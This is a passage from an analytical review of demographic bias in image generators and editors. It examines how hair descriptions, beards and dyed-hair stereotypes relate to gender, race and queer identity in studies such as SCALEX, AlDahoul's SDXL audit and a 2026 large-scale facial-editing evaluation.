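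Distance predicted the pictures less well in SDXL than in version 1.5, with a correlation of about −0.69. The paper reports no hair scores for SDXL, although testing 20 captions with 60 seeds each would have taken only about two hours on the study's single graphics card, at about 6.3 seconds to extract each vector.

The choice of reference words can also affect a score. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, replacing "female" and "male" with "woman" and "man" gave similar occupation results (a correlation of 0.92), while "Ms." and "Mr." gave less similar ones (0.72). In SDXL, the correlation for these titles was 0.50. For race, the hair results use the word "African", and no comparison with "Black" or "African American" has been published. The paper also doesn't list the other racial groups, although the average depends on them.

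### What the distances mix together

Each caption describes more than one feature, so its score can't be attributed to any one of them. The caption with the highest male score describes a bald head and a beard, and the one with the highest female score combines length, curls and highlights. These combinations came from ChatGPT, which may have paired the buzz cut with a "well-defined jawline" because such pairings are common in writing about men. Scoring four captions (baldness only, a beard only, both and neither) would separate the effects of those two features.

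The reference portraits also show hair, so a caption about long hair will lie close to a portrait of a long-haired woman partly because the hair matches, regardless of the face the caption produces. Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, found evidence that gender words in a prompt influence the hairstyle in the picture. They gave Stable Diffusion 2.0 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they mentioned a woman or a man, and ran an object detector on the pictures. In one set of prompts, none of which asked for a ponytail, only about 3% of the ponytails detected in places linked to a word in the prompt came from the masculine versions.

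The way SCALEX compares vectors could strengthen this effect. It keeps the numbers for each square of the grid separate instead of averaging over the picture, so the position of a feature affects the comparison. Two portraits with hair beside the neck would match in those squares even if the faces differed.

The CLIP check largely resolves this objection for gender, because the captions closer to "woman" did produce more pictures of women. Zeng and colleagues did not classify the hair pictures by perceived race, so their race scores show which captions resemble a portrait of an African person in H-space, but not how often those captions produce one.

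A score of zero can't be assumed to be neutral either, because every hair caption contains the word "person", which may already lean towards one gender. Subtracting the score of a plain "photo portrait of a person" from each hair score would isolate what the hair words add.

### The buzz cut

The buzz cut is the least obvious result in the ranking, because hair of any texture can be clipped short, while afros and dreadlocks depend on textured hair. The buzz-cut caption's score towards "African" was still 82% of the afro caption's. It was also 0.003 higher than the score for dreadlocks, but the scores have no margins of error, so the two are best treated as tied.

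Stable Diffusion may have learned the association from its training pictures, where Black people may appear with buzz cuts more often than White people do, relative to their numbers. That would still not make an African face the default, because White people outnumber Black people four to one in LAION-400M. Even if Black people in those pictures wore buzz cuts at three times the rate of White people, a generator that copied the data would draw four White people with buzz cuts for every three Black people with them.

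The result could also have little to do with skin or facial features. If the model's portrait of an African person usually has very short hair, the buzz-cut caption would match its hair. If that portrait is usually a man, the shaven face and strong jaw would match too. The other captions may also make the buzz cut look closer than it is, because eight of the 20 mention straight or wavy hair, which would push them away from "African", whereas a buzz cut is too short to show much texture.

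The ranking offers a little evidence against the simplest of these explanations, that short hair alone brings a caption close to "African". If it did, the bald head and the short crop with faded sides should have scored well too, but neither reached the top three. However, the bald caption includes a beard and the crop has a defined part, and these details could have affected their scores.

A better test would compare the plain prompt "a photo portrait of a person with a buzz cut" with separate portraits of men and women from each group, then generate pictures and ask people to label the perceived race. An experimenter could also use image editing, which allows each test to start from the same face. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) includes the buzz cut among its edits. Until someone runs such a test on the generator itself, the buzz-cut score is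 worth following up but too weak to support a claim about what users will see.

### Tracing gender from prompt to picture

Other measurements support the suspicion that "person" leans towards men. Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) tested versions 1.4, 2.0 and 2.1 of the model in *Revealing Gender Bias from Prompt to Image in Stable Diffusion*, the journal version of their earlier work. They took captions that mentioned a "person" or "people", made one copy about women and one about men, and generated an image from each of the three captions using the same seed. They compared the neutral version with the other two at three stages: the encoded prompt, the compressed picture after the last denoising step, and the finished image.

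The neutral prompt was closer to the masculine prompt than to the feminine one at every stage, in all three models and all five sets of prompts. The earlier version of the study gives similarity figures for one set, where 1 means identical direction. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the encoded neutral prompt had a similarity of 0.931 to the masculine prompt and 0.909 to the feminine one. After denoising, the figures were 0.798 and 0.770.

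The gaps are small but consistent. Wu and colleagues conclude that the bias originates in the encoded text and persists through the rest of the process. Their measurements show that the encoded text is already biased, but not that this causes the bias in the picture. In versions 2.0 and 2.1, the gap is only 0.002 in the text, against more than 0.02 after denoising. The stages use different kinds of vectors, so these numbers don't prove that the gap grows, but the denoising network may add bias of its own. For the hair captions, the finding suggests that the effect of a hairstyle description must outweigh a slight male default before the caption scores as female.

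### Isolating hair features

Whereas SCALEX compares whole vectors, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to break them into parts in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They worked at the same middle layer of the U-Net, where a single number in a vector often responds to several unrelated things, so they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. Ideally, each feature stands for one visible property.

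Next, they trained a simple classifier to predict gender from the middle layer and calculated how much each feature contributed to its prediction. They added up these contributions over many generated samples and kept the features with the most influence. They then strengthened or weakened those features during generation and looked at how the pictures changed.

Among the features that affected perceived gender, the researchers identified one for short hair and one for moustaches. This is stronger evidence of a causal role than a measured distance, because they changed the features and observed the results. It also suggests that the model builds a person's apparent gender partly out of hair, so the two may not be fully separable inside it.

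This evidence has limits. The researchers named the features by looking at pictures, so a feature they called "short hair" might also alter the jaw or the skin. They used two generators, Stable Diffusion and one trained only on CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits in which hair and gender are closely tied. They started from gender and found hair among its components, so they did not test the effect of prompting for a hairstyle.

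Race proved harder to isolate than gender. In Stable Diffusion, adjusting the gender features for four occupations reduced the distance from an even gender split from 0.564 to 0.046, while adjusting the race features reduced the corresponding distance for race only from 0.558 to 0.401. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not identify some racial features precisely. This is another reason to trust SCALEX's gender scores more than its race scores.

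Another internal measure uses attention maps, which record the parts of a picture that the model links to each word in the prompt. *BiasMap* (2025) compared the maps for occupations with those for gender and race words in Stable Diffusion, and found a large overlap between "nurse" and gender words. Some overlap is unavoidable, since the occupation and the gender word describe the same person. The method might suit hair better, because the hair and the face occupy different parts of a portrait. If the map for "afro" regularly covered the cheeks and forehead as well as the hair, that would suggest the word also affects how the model draws the face.

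### Newer generators

No one appears to have published a repetition of the SCALEX hair ranking on a transformer-based generator, the type behind most current systems. The method cannot be applied unchanged, because these generators have no narrow middle layer. *FairFlow* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that these models process pieces of the text and picture together through a long stack of similar layers, and that the text and picture can influence each other throughout.

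*Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* used classifiers that detect gender from an image generator's internal activations. For Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, both transformer models, the researchers trained a classifier on a layer halfway through the network. They used it to steer a language model towards prompts that would produce images of men without mentioning gender. With Flux, the share of men rose from 55% for unguided prompts to at most 68%.

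That is a modest effect. Telling the language model to bias its prompts subtly towards men produced 81%, with no access to Flux's internal layers. In SDXL, a U-Net model, the guided search did better than the plain instruction, with 95% against 90%. Gender may be harder to read from the middle of a transformer, but the comparison is uneven because, to save computing time, the researchers tested each candidate prompt on one noise sample in the transformer models instead of their usual ten.

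Chen and colleagues looked for the most influential layers in FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3. They ran two prompts from the same seed, copied one layer's output from the first run into the second, and measured how far the second image moved towards the first. A few layers had most of the influence. The early ones set up the structure of the image, the middle ones drew stereotyped concepts from the text, and the late ones spread those concepts across the image.

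Their bias tests used occupations, but the same procedure would work for hair. A researcher could run "a person with a bob" and "a person with a buzz cut" from the same seed and copy layers from one run to the other, one at a time. If copying some layer changed the haircut but not the face, the model would be processing hair and face at least partly separately. If the perceived gender or race changed whenever the haircut did, the hair words and the group would be linked throughout the network.

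## Prompts that name a group and the hair that comes back

Audits can also name a group in the prompt, such as "a photo of a Middle Eastern man", without specifying hair or beard, and examine what the generator produces. The most detailed evidence comes from AlDahoul and colleagues' audit of Stable Diffusion XL, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025.

### Bearded men in Stable Diffusion XL

AlDahoul and colleagues began with 10,000 pictures from the prompt "a photo of a person". They trained a classifier to sort the faces into two genders and six races: Asian, Black, Indian, Latino, Middle Eastern and White. It classified 65% of the people as men, 47% as White and 33% as Black, but only 5% as Indian and 3% as Asian. They also tested it on SDXL pictures whose prompts named a group. Its labels matched the gender in the prompt every time and the race 88% of the time, with the lowest accuracy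 on Latino faces.

A sample of 88,714 faces from LAION-5B, a larger relative of LAION-400M, was 63% White and evenly split by gender. The researchers conclude that the training data cannot fully explain SDXL's biases. However, they selected the sample partly by searching captions for "woman" or "man", and a prompt about "a person" is more like the captions without those words. Seshadri and colleagues found that this kind of mismatch between prompts and captions can make a model seem to amplify the bias in its training data.

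The team then generated 10,000 pictures for each of 32 professions and eight attributes, including "beautiful", "intelligent", "poor", "criminal" and "terrorist". Women made up 99% of the nurses and 5% of the doctors. White was the most common race in most professions, but 88% of the security guards were Black. Most of the "criminal" and "poor" people were Black, while the "terrorists" were most often Middle Eastern and never White.

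The evidence on beards is much weaker than these counts. The researchers looked at what they call a very small random sample of SDXL's images of Middle Eastern people. All the men had beards and brown skin, and the women had almost identical skin tones and appeared to wear traditional dress. Their summary also describes nearly all the men as wearing traditional attire, but they give no percentages, so "nearly all" refers only to the few pictures they looked at.

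To measure homogenization more systematically, they generated 1,000 pictures for each race and used a face-recognition network to convert each face into a vector. Each picture then received a score:

similarity score = average cosine similarity to every other picture of the same race

Cosine similarity is 1 minus the cosine distance used in SCALEX, so a higher score means the faces are more alike. Middle Eastern faces had the highest average, 0.61, and White faces had the lowest. The score covers the whole face, so it doesn't measure how much of the resemblance comes from beards. It also pools men and women, so if SDXL drew one race mostly as men, that race would tend to score higher even if the men varied.

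The beard also appears with a much more damaging prompt, "a terrorist." Stanford HAI's *Demographic Stereotypes* (2023) describes how Stable Diffusion responded with brown faces, dark hair and beards. These faces are nearly the same as the ones generated for an ethnic group.

### Rebalancing the groups and varying the faces

AlDahoul and colleagues built two modified versions of SDXL. The first, SDXL-Inc, changes how often each group appears. To build it, they generated portraits of people in 21 professions for each of 12 combinations of race and gender, then used each set to train a small add-on to the model. For each new picture, the program picks one of the 12 add-ons at random. Users can set the odds, which the researchers made equal.

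| Profession | Women, SDXL | Women, SDXL-Inc | Most common race, SDXL | Same race, SDXL-Inc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 5% | 50% | White, 62% | 17% |
| Nurse | 99% | 52% | White, 64% | 17% |
| Musician | 1% | 51% | Black, 52% | 17% |
| Security guard | 0.1% | 49% | Black, 88% | 20% |

The method also worked for professions outside the training set, such as musicians, but the races were not perfectly balanced. The classifier labeled 28% of the doctors as Middle Eastern and only 6% as Latino, when equal shares would be about 17% each. Some of that gap may come from the classifier, which has trouble with Latino faces.

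SDXL-Inc was trained on SDXL's own portraits, so the Middle Eastern men it generates probably have the same beards. The team's alternative uses the language model GPT-4 to insert a random race or gender into prompts that lack one, but SDXL would still generate its usual picture of a Middle Eastern person when the inserted term is "Middle Eastern".

The second version, SDXL-Div, addresses this by learning from about 16,000 Flickr portraits of real people, which the researchers' classifier had labelled by race. The average similarity between Middle Eastern faces fell from 0.61 to 0.41, and between Latino faces from 0.54 to 0.39. Sample pictures of Middle Eastern men also look more varied, but the researchers again did not count the beards.

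### Do the pictures change what people believe?

The same team ran a survey experiment to test whether such pictures affect viewers. They registered their plan in advance and recruited US residents whose first language was English. Each participant looked at six pictures, answered questions about each one, and then estimated a percentage. For each question, another 135 people gave an estimate without seeing any pictures.

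| Participants estimated | Ordinary SDXL pictures | More inclusive pictures |
|---|---|---|
| How many US chefs, dietitians or journalists are White | All White | One person of each race |
| How many US accountants, tailors or mathematicians are men | All men | Half men, half women |
| How many Middle Eastern men have beards | All bearded | Varied facial hair |
| How many Middle Eastern women wear head covers | All covered | Half covered |

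Compared with seeing no pictures, the inclusive pictures lowered the estimates for all four questions. The ordinary pictures raised them for every question except the one about White workers, where the change was not statistically significant. Telling participants that the pictures came from an AI model or from an artist made no significant difference.

AlDahoul and colleagues present these results as box plots with significance levels and give no standardized effect sizes. They chose the sample size to detect a medium effect, a shift of half a standard deviation, but that planning target doesn't measure how far the estimates moved.

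The beard question comes closest to testing the effect of hair, but the experiment did not isolate hair from other features. The two sets of pictures showed different men from different versions of the model, and the men could also differ in age, skin tone and clothing. Participants had to describe each man's facial hair before estimating how common beards are, which would have drawn their attention to it. Showing the same six men with and without beards would be a cleaner test.

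A lower estimate isn't necessarily more accurate. Portraits of six clean-shaven men would presumably have lowered it further, whatever the true share of Middle Eastern men with beards. The experiment shows that a handful of generated portraits can shift people's immediate impressions of a group, but not whether the shift lasts.

### Purple hair, pink hair and queer people

In April 2024, *Wired* magazine published an investigation of how image generators depict queer people. *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues, 2025) says the investigation found that models such as DALL-E 3, Midjourney and Sora produced highly stereotyped pictures, and gives purple hair as an example. GZERO Media adds that the people were usually White when the prompt didn't specify an ethnicity. According to Xtra Magazine, the investigation also described lesbians with nose rings and stern expressions.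 None of these accounts gives a count, so they show that the stereotype appeared in several commercial products but not how often.

GZERO Media suggests that the training data may contain a disproportionate number of queer people with brightly coloured hair. Selective captioning could produce that pattern even if most queer people in the pictures had undyed hair. A photograph of a nonbinary accountant with brown hair is unlikely to be captioned "nonbinary", whereas a picture made to illustrate the word will be, and may show brightly coloured hair to signal the identity.

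A well-known example appeared the same month in the Cass Review, a report on NHS England's gender services for young people. PinkNews' *Cass report used AI-generated image of gender non-conforming child* (2024) describes a portrait on page 233 of a child with short pink and blonde hair. A reverse image search led to Adobe Stock, where the image's title included "non-binary teen" and "Generative AI". PinkNews also searched the site for "non-binary teenager" and found many AI-generated teenagers with short pink hair and piercings.

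The review's team told 404 Media (*Review Used By UK to Limit Gender Affirming Care Uses Images*) that the report used stock images, "some real and some AI", and that it had avoided pictures that could identify anyone. Nothing in the report indicated that some of the children were artificial. Xtra Magazine wrote as if the review contained several pink-haired children, but PinkNews and 404 Media identify only one. Nobody has established which generator produced that picture, so it is better evidence of how such images circulate than of what any model tends to produce. Sourojit Ghosh, who has studied Stable Diffusion's portrayal of nonbinary people, told 404 Media that such images could convince young people that there is a "correct" way to look trans or nonbinary.

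The stereotypes go beyond hair colour. In an example from *Stereotypes and Smut* (2023), OpenAI's DALL-E 2 drew transgender women only with features usually considered masculine, such as a muscular build or facial hair, and all of them were White.

Taylor and colleagues heard different complaints about DALL-E 3 in online workshops with 13 queer artists over five weeks. One artist collected six pictures from the prompt "a queer person" and objected that the people all looked very thin, rich and about 22. All but one wore rainbow clothing or pins. Another collected 18 pictures from the same prompt and found almost no feminine people.

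The workshop did not measure hair, and purple hair comes up only in the summary of *Wired*'s article. The artists entered 2,092 image prompts, and the moderation system refused 401 of them. The researchers kept the prompts but not the pictures, so nobody can count hair colours except in the images that artists saved on slides. Some artists used GPT-4 to write more detailed prompts, but this did not always help. One revised a prompt over seven turns and still could not overcome DALL-E 3's tendency to produce polished, symmetrical pictures.

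*Exclusive Flux* (Vonderhaar, Taylor and colleagues, 2025), a larger audit, tested Fluxmania V, a version of the Flux generator, with 160 pictures for each of 30 prompts. When the researchers asked for a romantic nonbinary couple, 86% of the pictures showed a heterosexual couple, and only six of the 160 included someone who looked nonbinary to them. Across all the prompts, about 98% of the nonbinary figures fit another stereotype, that of masculine-looking people in feminine clothes. The researchers identified nonbinary people by appearance, so they would have counted someone with an ordinary man's haircut and a plain shirt as a man, even if the prompt had specified a nonbinary person. They acknowledge that relying on conventional gender presentation is limiting.

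Studies of beauty have also used hair words in prompts without measuring the hair in the pictures. For *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made 5,984 pictures with two open models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite. Their prompts named a man, a woman or a nonbinary person and added a trait that GPT-4 had helped classify as positive, negative or neutral. "Frizzy hair" was one of the negative traits. Women and nonbinary social media users then rated 1,200 of the pictures. They judged the nonbinary people to be younger and more sexualized, which fits the artist's complaint about 22-year-olds. The results cover skin tone, age and sexualization, so they don't show whether the models drew frizzy hair when asked or drew smoother hair instead.

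No 2026 study appears to have counted hair colours, textures or beards by group in a current commercial generator. The purple-hair reports are more than two years old, and newer models may have kept the stereotype, lost it or replaced it with another.

### Why dyed hair need not produce a nonbinary person

A generator could give most nonbinary people dyed hair and still rarely produce a nonbinary person when prompted for dyed hair. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 generated portraits, 100 come from prompts for a nonbinary person. If 80% of those 100 portraits show dyed hair, compared with 5% of the rest, then 575 portraits show dyed hair, and only 80 of them (about 14%) come from prompts for a nonbinary person.

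| | Dyed hair | Undyed hair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonbinary | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Of the 100 nonbinary people, 80 have dyed hair (80%). Of the 575 people with dyed hair, 80 are nonbinary (14%). Dyed hair is still a clue, because it raises the chance that someone is nonbinary from 1% to 14%, but about six in seven people with dyed hair are not nonbinary.

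Bayes' rule applies here again, so the answer depends heavily on group size. With the same rates but 100 people in each group, 80 nonbinary people and five others would have dyed hair, and 94% of those with dyed hair would be nonbinary. The Adobe Stock series behind the Cass Review picture is an extreme case. 404 Media found that everyone with pink or purple hair in its 35 images was labelled nonbinary. A generator trained on many sets like it could learn the association in both directions.

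The same caution applies to beards. Middle Eastern and Latino people together made up about 12% of SDXL's pictures of "a person". Even if every Middle Eastern man in those pictures had a beard, most of the bearded men could still be White or Black.

An auditor who knows how often the prompt "a nonbinary person" produces pink hair can't simply calculate how often "a person with pink hair" produces someone who looks nonbinary. These are separate prompts, and captions and guidance can affect them differently. The pink-hair prompt is also harder to score, because raters can record only perceived gender.

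AlDahoul and colleagues ran one prompt that specified dyed hair, "a headshot of a person with green hair and eyeglasses", and SDXL generated mostly White people. It also generated mostly White people for four prompts that didn't mention hair, including one with the Eiffel Tower in the background, so the green hair may not be the reason.

According to the classifier, the rebalanced SDXL-Inc produced the intended race in 87% of the Eiffel Tower pictures but only 60% of those with green hair and glasses, the lowest rate among the five prompts. Asking for green hair may have made the model less likely to produce the intended race, or the hair and glasses may have caused the classifier to mislabel the faces.

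## Editing experiments: what else changes when only the hair should

An image editor takes an existing portrait and an instruction such as "give this person a bob", and returns the portrait with that change. Editing is a stronger test of a hair word than generating new pictures, because a generated picture of a person with a bob and one of a person with a buzz cut usually show different people, even when both start from the same seed. With editing, an experimenter can compare the same person's face before and after one requested change. If the portrait is a photograph, the person also has a real gender and skin tone, which a generated person lacks.

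Editing experiments can underestimate a model's bias. The original portrait supplies a lot of information about the face, and developers build editors to preserve it, so a hair word could strongly affect a face generated from scratch but hardly affect an existing one. An unchanged face therefore doesn't rule out an association in a generator, though a changed face is good evidence of one.

Some edits change only the hair. In an example from *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), Google's editor Nano Banana, given a portrait and the Chinese name for a "foil perm", added short, tight curls and left the rest of the portrait stable. One example can't show how often editors do this.

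*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) changed the face and altered the hair only where needed. BET's *When AI Meets Hair Bias* describes pictures of a Black woman in which only the hairstyle differed.

### Damage to a face and movement towards a group

An editor can harm a portrait in two ways that are easy to confuse. It can damage the face so that the person no longer looks like themselves, and it may do this more often to one group than to another. It can also make the person look more like a member of a particular group, such as men or White people.

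Suppose an editor gives buzz cuts to 100 women and 100 men, and 20 of the 200 come back with a different perceived gender. If ten women now look like men and ten men look like women, the editor is unreliable, but the buzz cut has not pushed faces towards either gender. If all 20 are women who now look like men, it has. A simple measure separates the two cases:

net movement towards a group = (faces that join the group − faces that leave it) / all faces edited

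The editor changed the same number of faces in both cases, but net movement towards men is 0 in the first and 10% in the second. Only the second result would show that the hair word carries demographic content. If an editor damaged 15 men's faces and five women's without consistently shifting them towards either gender, it would work worse for men, but that would not show that it associates buzz cuts with men.

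Some image editors alter faces regardless of the instruction, so the experiment needs a control edit, such as adding glasses to the same 200 portraits. Subtracting the net movement after the control edit from the net movement after the haircut edit leaves the part due to the haircut.

*Racial Bias in the Beautyverse* (2022) makes the before-and-after comparison for race. The researchers applied beauty filters to face photographs and ran race classifiers on 5,000 images. The classifiers were more likely to label a beautified face as White, whatever the person's race. The same comparison would work for haircut edits, although these filters did not involve haircuts.

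### Measuring changes nobody asked for

Over-editing means changing more than the user requested, such as lightening someone's skin when asked to shorten their hair. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure it. The BPM score, from *Balancing Preservation and Modification* (2025), divides an image into regions the instruction should affect and regions it shouldn't, and scores them separately. DICE, from *What Changed?* (2025), uses a model that processes images and text to find the differences between the original and edited images and check them against the instruction.

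More recent work takes similar approaches. *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (2026) uses a model to list the requested changes that are missing and the visible changes that nobody requested. *MTEdit* (2026) uses a single score, which falls when an unrequested change affects another part of the picture.

A region-based score would detect lightened skin after a haircut, since the face should have stayed the same. It would penalize darkened skin just as much, so the score alone would not show whether the edit moved the portrait towards a particular group. Haircuts also make the regions hard to define. Changing long hair to a buzz cut exposes ears and a neck that the editing model has to generate, and those new pixels are part of the requested edit. A list of changes is more useful here because it can record whether the skin became lighter or darker, provided the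 model that writes the list detects the change.

### Six editors and a million pictures

The largest test of hair editing is *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, which Rahul Nair, Saurav Pandit and Hannah Kerner published in August 2026. They tested Nano Banana (the Gemini 2.5 version), Qwen-Edit, Bagel-Edit, SeedEdit 3.0, Flux.1 Kontext-Pro and Flux.1-Dev. All six date from 2025 or earlier, so newer editors may behave differently.

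The portraits came from two collections of celebrity photographs, CelebA (549 portraits) and CelebSET (517). Both label gender and age, and CelebSET also labels skin as light or dark. The researchers left SeedEdit out of the CelebA tests to save money.

Each portrait went through 35 sequences of four instructions, with each edit building on the last. Ten sequences dealt only with hair and facial hair, ten with hats and glasses, five with the direction of the head, and ten with a mixture. One hair sequence asked for caramel brown hair, then pin-straight hair, then lavender hair, and finally a bob. This produced about 200,000 sequences and a million pictures.

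To find over-edits, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash describe every picture under eight headings: hair colour, hair type, hairstyle, moustache, beard, hat, glasses and head position. If the instruction was "make the person's hair crimson red" and the beard entry changed from "clean shaven" to "stubble", that counted as one over-edit. They collected the results in a table of 35 rows and 35 columns, in which each row is a requested change and each column is a change that appeared. For each sequence they also calculated

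over-editing rate = number of over-edits / number of instructions

Two over-edits in a sequence of four instructions give a rate of 0.5, or 50 per 100 instructions.

To compare groups, they used the Wasserstein distance, which is the area between two cumulative distributions:

W = ∫ |F₁(x) − F₂(x)| dx

Here F₁(x) is the share of the first group's sequences with an over-editing rate of *x* or less, and F₂(x) is the same share for the second group. If the men's rates were the women's with ten points added to each, the distance would be 10. Nair and colleagues treated a distance above 3 as a prominent bias if it was also statistically significant. The distance doesn't show which group fared worse, so they compared the averages to find out.

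All six editors over-edited. The reported average is about 25 over-edits per 100 instructions, but Flux.1-Dev raises it a lot. This model was designed mainly to generate pictures, and its edits often look like cartoons. Without Flux.1-Dev, the average is about 17 for CelebA and 21 for CelebSET.

In the hair sequences, every editor over-edited men more than women on CelebA, and dark-skinned men more than any other group on CelebSET.

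| Over-edits per 100 hair instructions | CelebA men | CelebA women | CelebSET dark-skinned men | CelebSET next-highest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | 18.0 | 12.6 | 32.1 | 15.3 (dark-skinned women) |
| Bagel-Edit | 23.5 | 14.4 | 38.7 | 23.2 (light-skinned women) |
| Flux.1 Kontext-Pro | 25.5 | 14.7 | 38.5 | 20.9 (dark-skinned women) |
| Qwen-Edit | 30.4 | 20.4 | 49.9 | 28.5 (light-skinned women) |
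| SeedEdit 3.0 | Not tested | Not tested | 33.3 | 17.0 (light-skinned men) |
| Flux.1-Dev | 85.0 | 51.6 | 106.7 | 76.9 (light-skinned men) |

The headings may explain part of the gap between men and women, since two of the eight concern facial hair and most women have none for an editor to remove or reshape. They can't explain all of it, because for four of the six editors the next-highest group on CelebSET was women, not light-skinned men.

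Errors in the descriptions could also contribute. On 300 test pictures, Gemini's descriptions matched those of human annotators on about 80% of entries, but they were poor on hair type. The annotators left hair type blank 96 times, for instance when a buzz cut was too short to show texture, and Gemini left it blank in only two of those cases. If Gemini labeled a cropped head "straight" before an edit and "curly" after it, the researchers would have recorded an over-edit that never happened. This error is most likely for people with very short hair.

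The sample also includes few people. The 95 portraits of dark-skinned men show only 16 celebrities, and the 39 of dark-skinned women show 15. Running each portrait through 35 sequences produces thousands of pictures but adds no new people. If the significance test treated the sequences as independent, it made the differences look more certain than they are. The pattern is still fairly convincing, because it recurs in all six editors.

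The group most affected by over-editing can also differ from the group that loses the most likeness. The researchers used a face-recognition network to score how closely each edited image still resembled other photographs of the same person. In Qwen-Edit's hair sequences on CelebSET, the score fell by an average of 52% for light-skinned women and 48% for dark-skinned women, the two largest drops. The same editor over-edited dark-skinned men most often.

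### Which hair edits had the largest gaps

In Appendix J, Nair and colleagues looked for the edits behind these differences. They calculated the distance between groups separately for each editing attribute, such as curly hair or a handlebar moustache. They say there are 40 attributes, but the ones they name match the 35 categories in their table of over-edits, and they don't explain the discrepancy. They then listed the ten attributes with the largest gaps for each editor and counted how many lists each attribute appeared in. They conclude that hair edits caused the highest demographic bias in almost all the editors.

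The table gives those counts for curly hair, brown hair and moustaches, along with the group with more over-edits. A dash means the attribute was not among the ten listed for that comparison. The Fu Manchu is a moustache with long ends that hang past the mouth.

| Requested edit | Gender, CelebA (5 editors) | Gender, CelebSET (6 editors) | Age, CelebA (5 editors) | Age, CelebSET (6 editors) | Skin tone, CelebSET (6 editors) |
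|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curly hair | 4, men | 6, men | 5, older | 6, older | 6, dark |
| Brown hair | 3, men | 6, men | 4, older | 4, older | 6, dark |
| Fu Manchu moustache | 3, men | 6, men | – | 2, older | 6, dark |
| Toothbrush moustache | – | 4, men | – | – | – |
| Pencil moustache | – | – | – | 2, older; 1, younger | – |

The direction of the gap is consistent, but the appendix doesn't give its size for any single edit. Hair accounts for 24 of the 35 categories (69%), so it would fill most of the lists even if hair edits were no worse than the rest. It fills 42 of the 50 places (84%) in the five published lists. Beanies and cowboy hats fill some of the others, again with more over-edits on men and dark-skinned people.

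Each row depends on only a few instructions. The "curly hair" category covers "spiral curl", "springy curl" and "coily hair", and the Fu Manchu result comes from a single instruction. The researchers' full collection of 169 phrases also includes "afro-textured hair" and "buzz cut", but none of the 35 sequences uses either. The study therefore can't show whether a buzz cut makes a face look more African, as the SCALEX scores suggested it might.

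Some of the recorded over-edits may be necessary to carry out the request. An editor can't give a man with a buzz cut visible spiral curls without lengthening his hair, and the loss of the buzz cut would then count as an unrequested change of hairstyle. On CelebSET, one of the frequent patterns after a request for curly hair was that some feature disappeared, though the researchers don't specify which. Similarly, a Fu Manchu moustache traditionally goes with shaved cheeks, so an editor that removes a man's beard to add one is arguably following the instruction. Both effects would raise the counts for people who start with very short hair or a beard.

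None of the table's eight headings covers skin tone, gender or race, so an editor could turn a woman into a man while adding a moustache, and the table would show no over-edit as long as hair, beard, accessories and pose stayed the same. Nair and colleagues found unequal over-editing, but they did not test whether edits made people look more like a particular gender or racial group.

The researchers found that asking for one hair feature could change others. When asked for a bob, three of the five editors tested on CelebA often made the hair straight as well, which the researchers attribute to a learned association between the two. Requests for a bob or for straight hair also often turned the hair brown. The researchers counted an over-edit as a pattern only if it appeared in at least 15% of the pictures.

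The straightened bob is the closest the study comes to showing a change in racial appearance. A woman with coily hair who asks for a bob and gets straight hair has lost a feature associated with her ancestry, even if her face is unchanged. The published patterns pool all the portraits, so they don't show how often this happened to women with textured hair.

In another check, the editors carried out 17 facial-hair instructions, such as adding a pencil moustache, about as well on women as on men, with no clear trend. That suggests they can put a moustache on a woman's portrait, but the researchers didn't record whether she still looked like a woman afterwards. They have published their pictures, so anyone could label perceived gender and race before and after each edit and calculate the net shift without making new images.

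### Beards that turned women into men

The clearest evidence that other features change with the hair comes from an older type of editor, built on generative adversarial networks. These learn to make pictures by training one network to produce images that another misclassifies as real. *A comprehensive survey on semantic facial attribute editing using generative adversarial networks* (2022) uses the term attribute entanglement for edits that change other features too. It attributes this to biological links between features and biases in the training data, both of which apply to hair.

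*IA-FaceS* (2022) compares several of these editors on the same portraits. When StyleGAN2 and ALAE added a beard to a woman, the gender changed as well. InterFaceGAN could hold the gender fixed, but then it failed to add the beard. In that model, what produced a beard seems to have overlapped heavily with what produced a man. The paper promotes its own editor, which avoided the problem, and illustrates the comparison with selected pictures, so it doesn't show how often each editor fails.

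Hair edits could also change a person's apparent ethnicity or age. *Face Identity-Aware Disentanglement in StyleGAN* (2023) cites as an advantage that its method could add hair without changing a person's ethnicity. It also acknowledges that every editor tested made faces look slightly older when adding a beard or making someone bald.

Changing the race depicted can also change the hair. When Shi and colleagues strengthened the features for "Black" inside a diffusion model, the people in the pictures often ended up with short hair. This fits one possible explanation for the buzz cut's position in SCALEX, that the model's typical portrait of an African person has very short hair.

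These older results show that editing hair can change other features of a portrait, and what those changes look like. But current editors follow written instructions and are trained on far more varied pictures, so the older results can't be used to estimate how often Nano Banana or Qwen-Edit turns a bearded woman into a man.

### Lighter skin in edited portraits

A February 2026 audit that was not about hair provides evidence of unrequested changes in newer editors. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) used 84 portraits from FairFace, a public set of face photographs labeled by race, gender and age, with one portrait for each combination of seven races, two genders and six age bands. They applied 20 editing instructions to every portrait in each of three open editors, FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, which produced 5,040 pictures.

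Ten of the instructions were to show the person in an occupation, such as senior executive or housekeeper. The other ten dealt with disability, ageing, pregnancy, poverty and similar subjects. None named a race, skin tone or gender, and none included a change of hairstyle. Only one mentioned hair, and it was to show the person 30 years older, with wrinkles and "graying hair".

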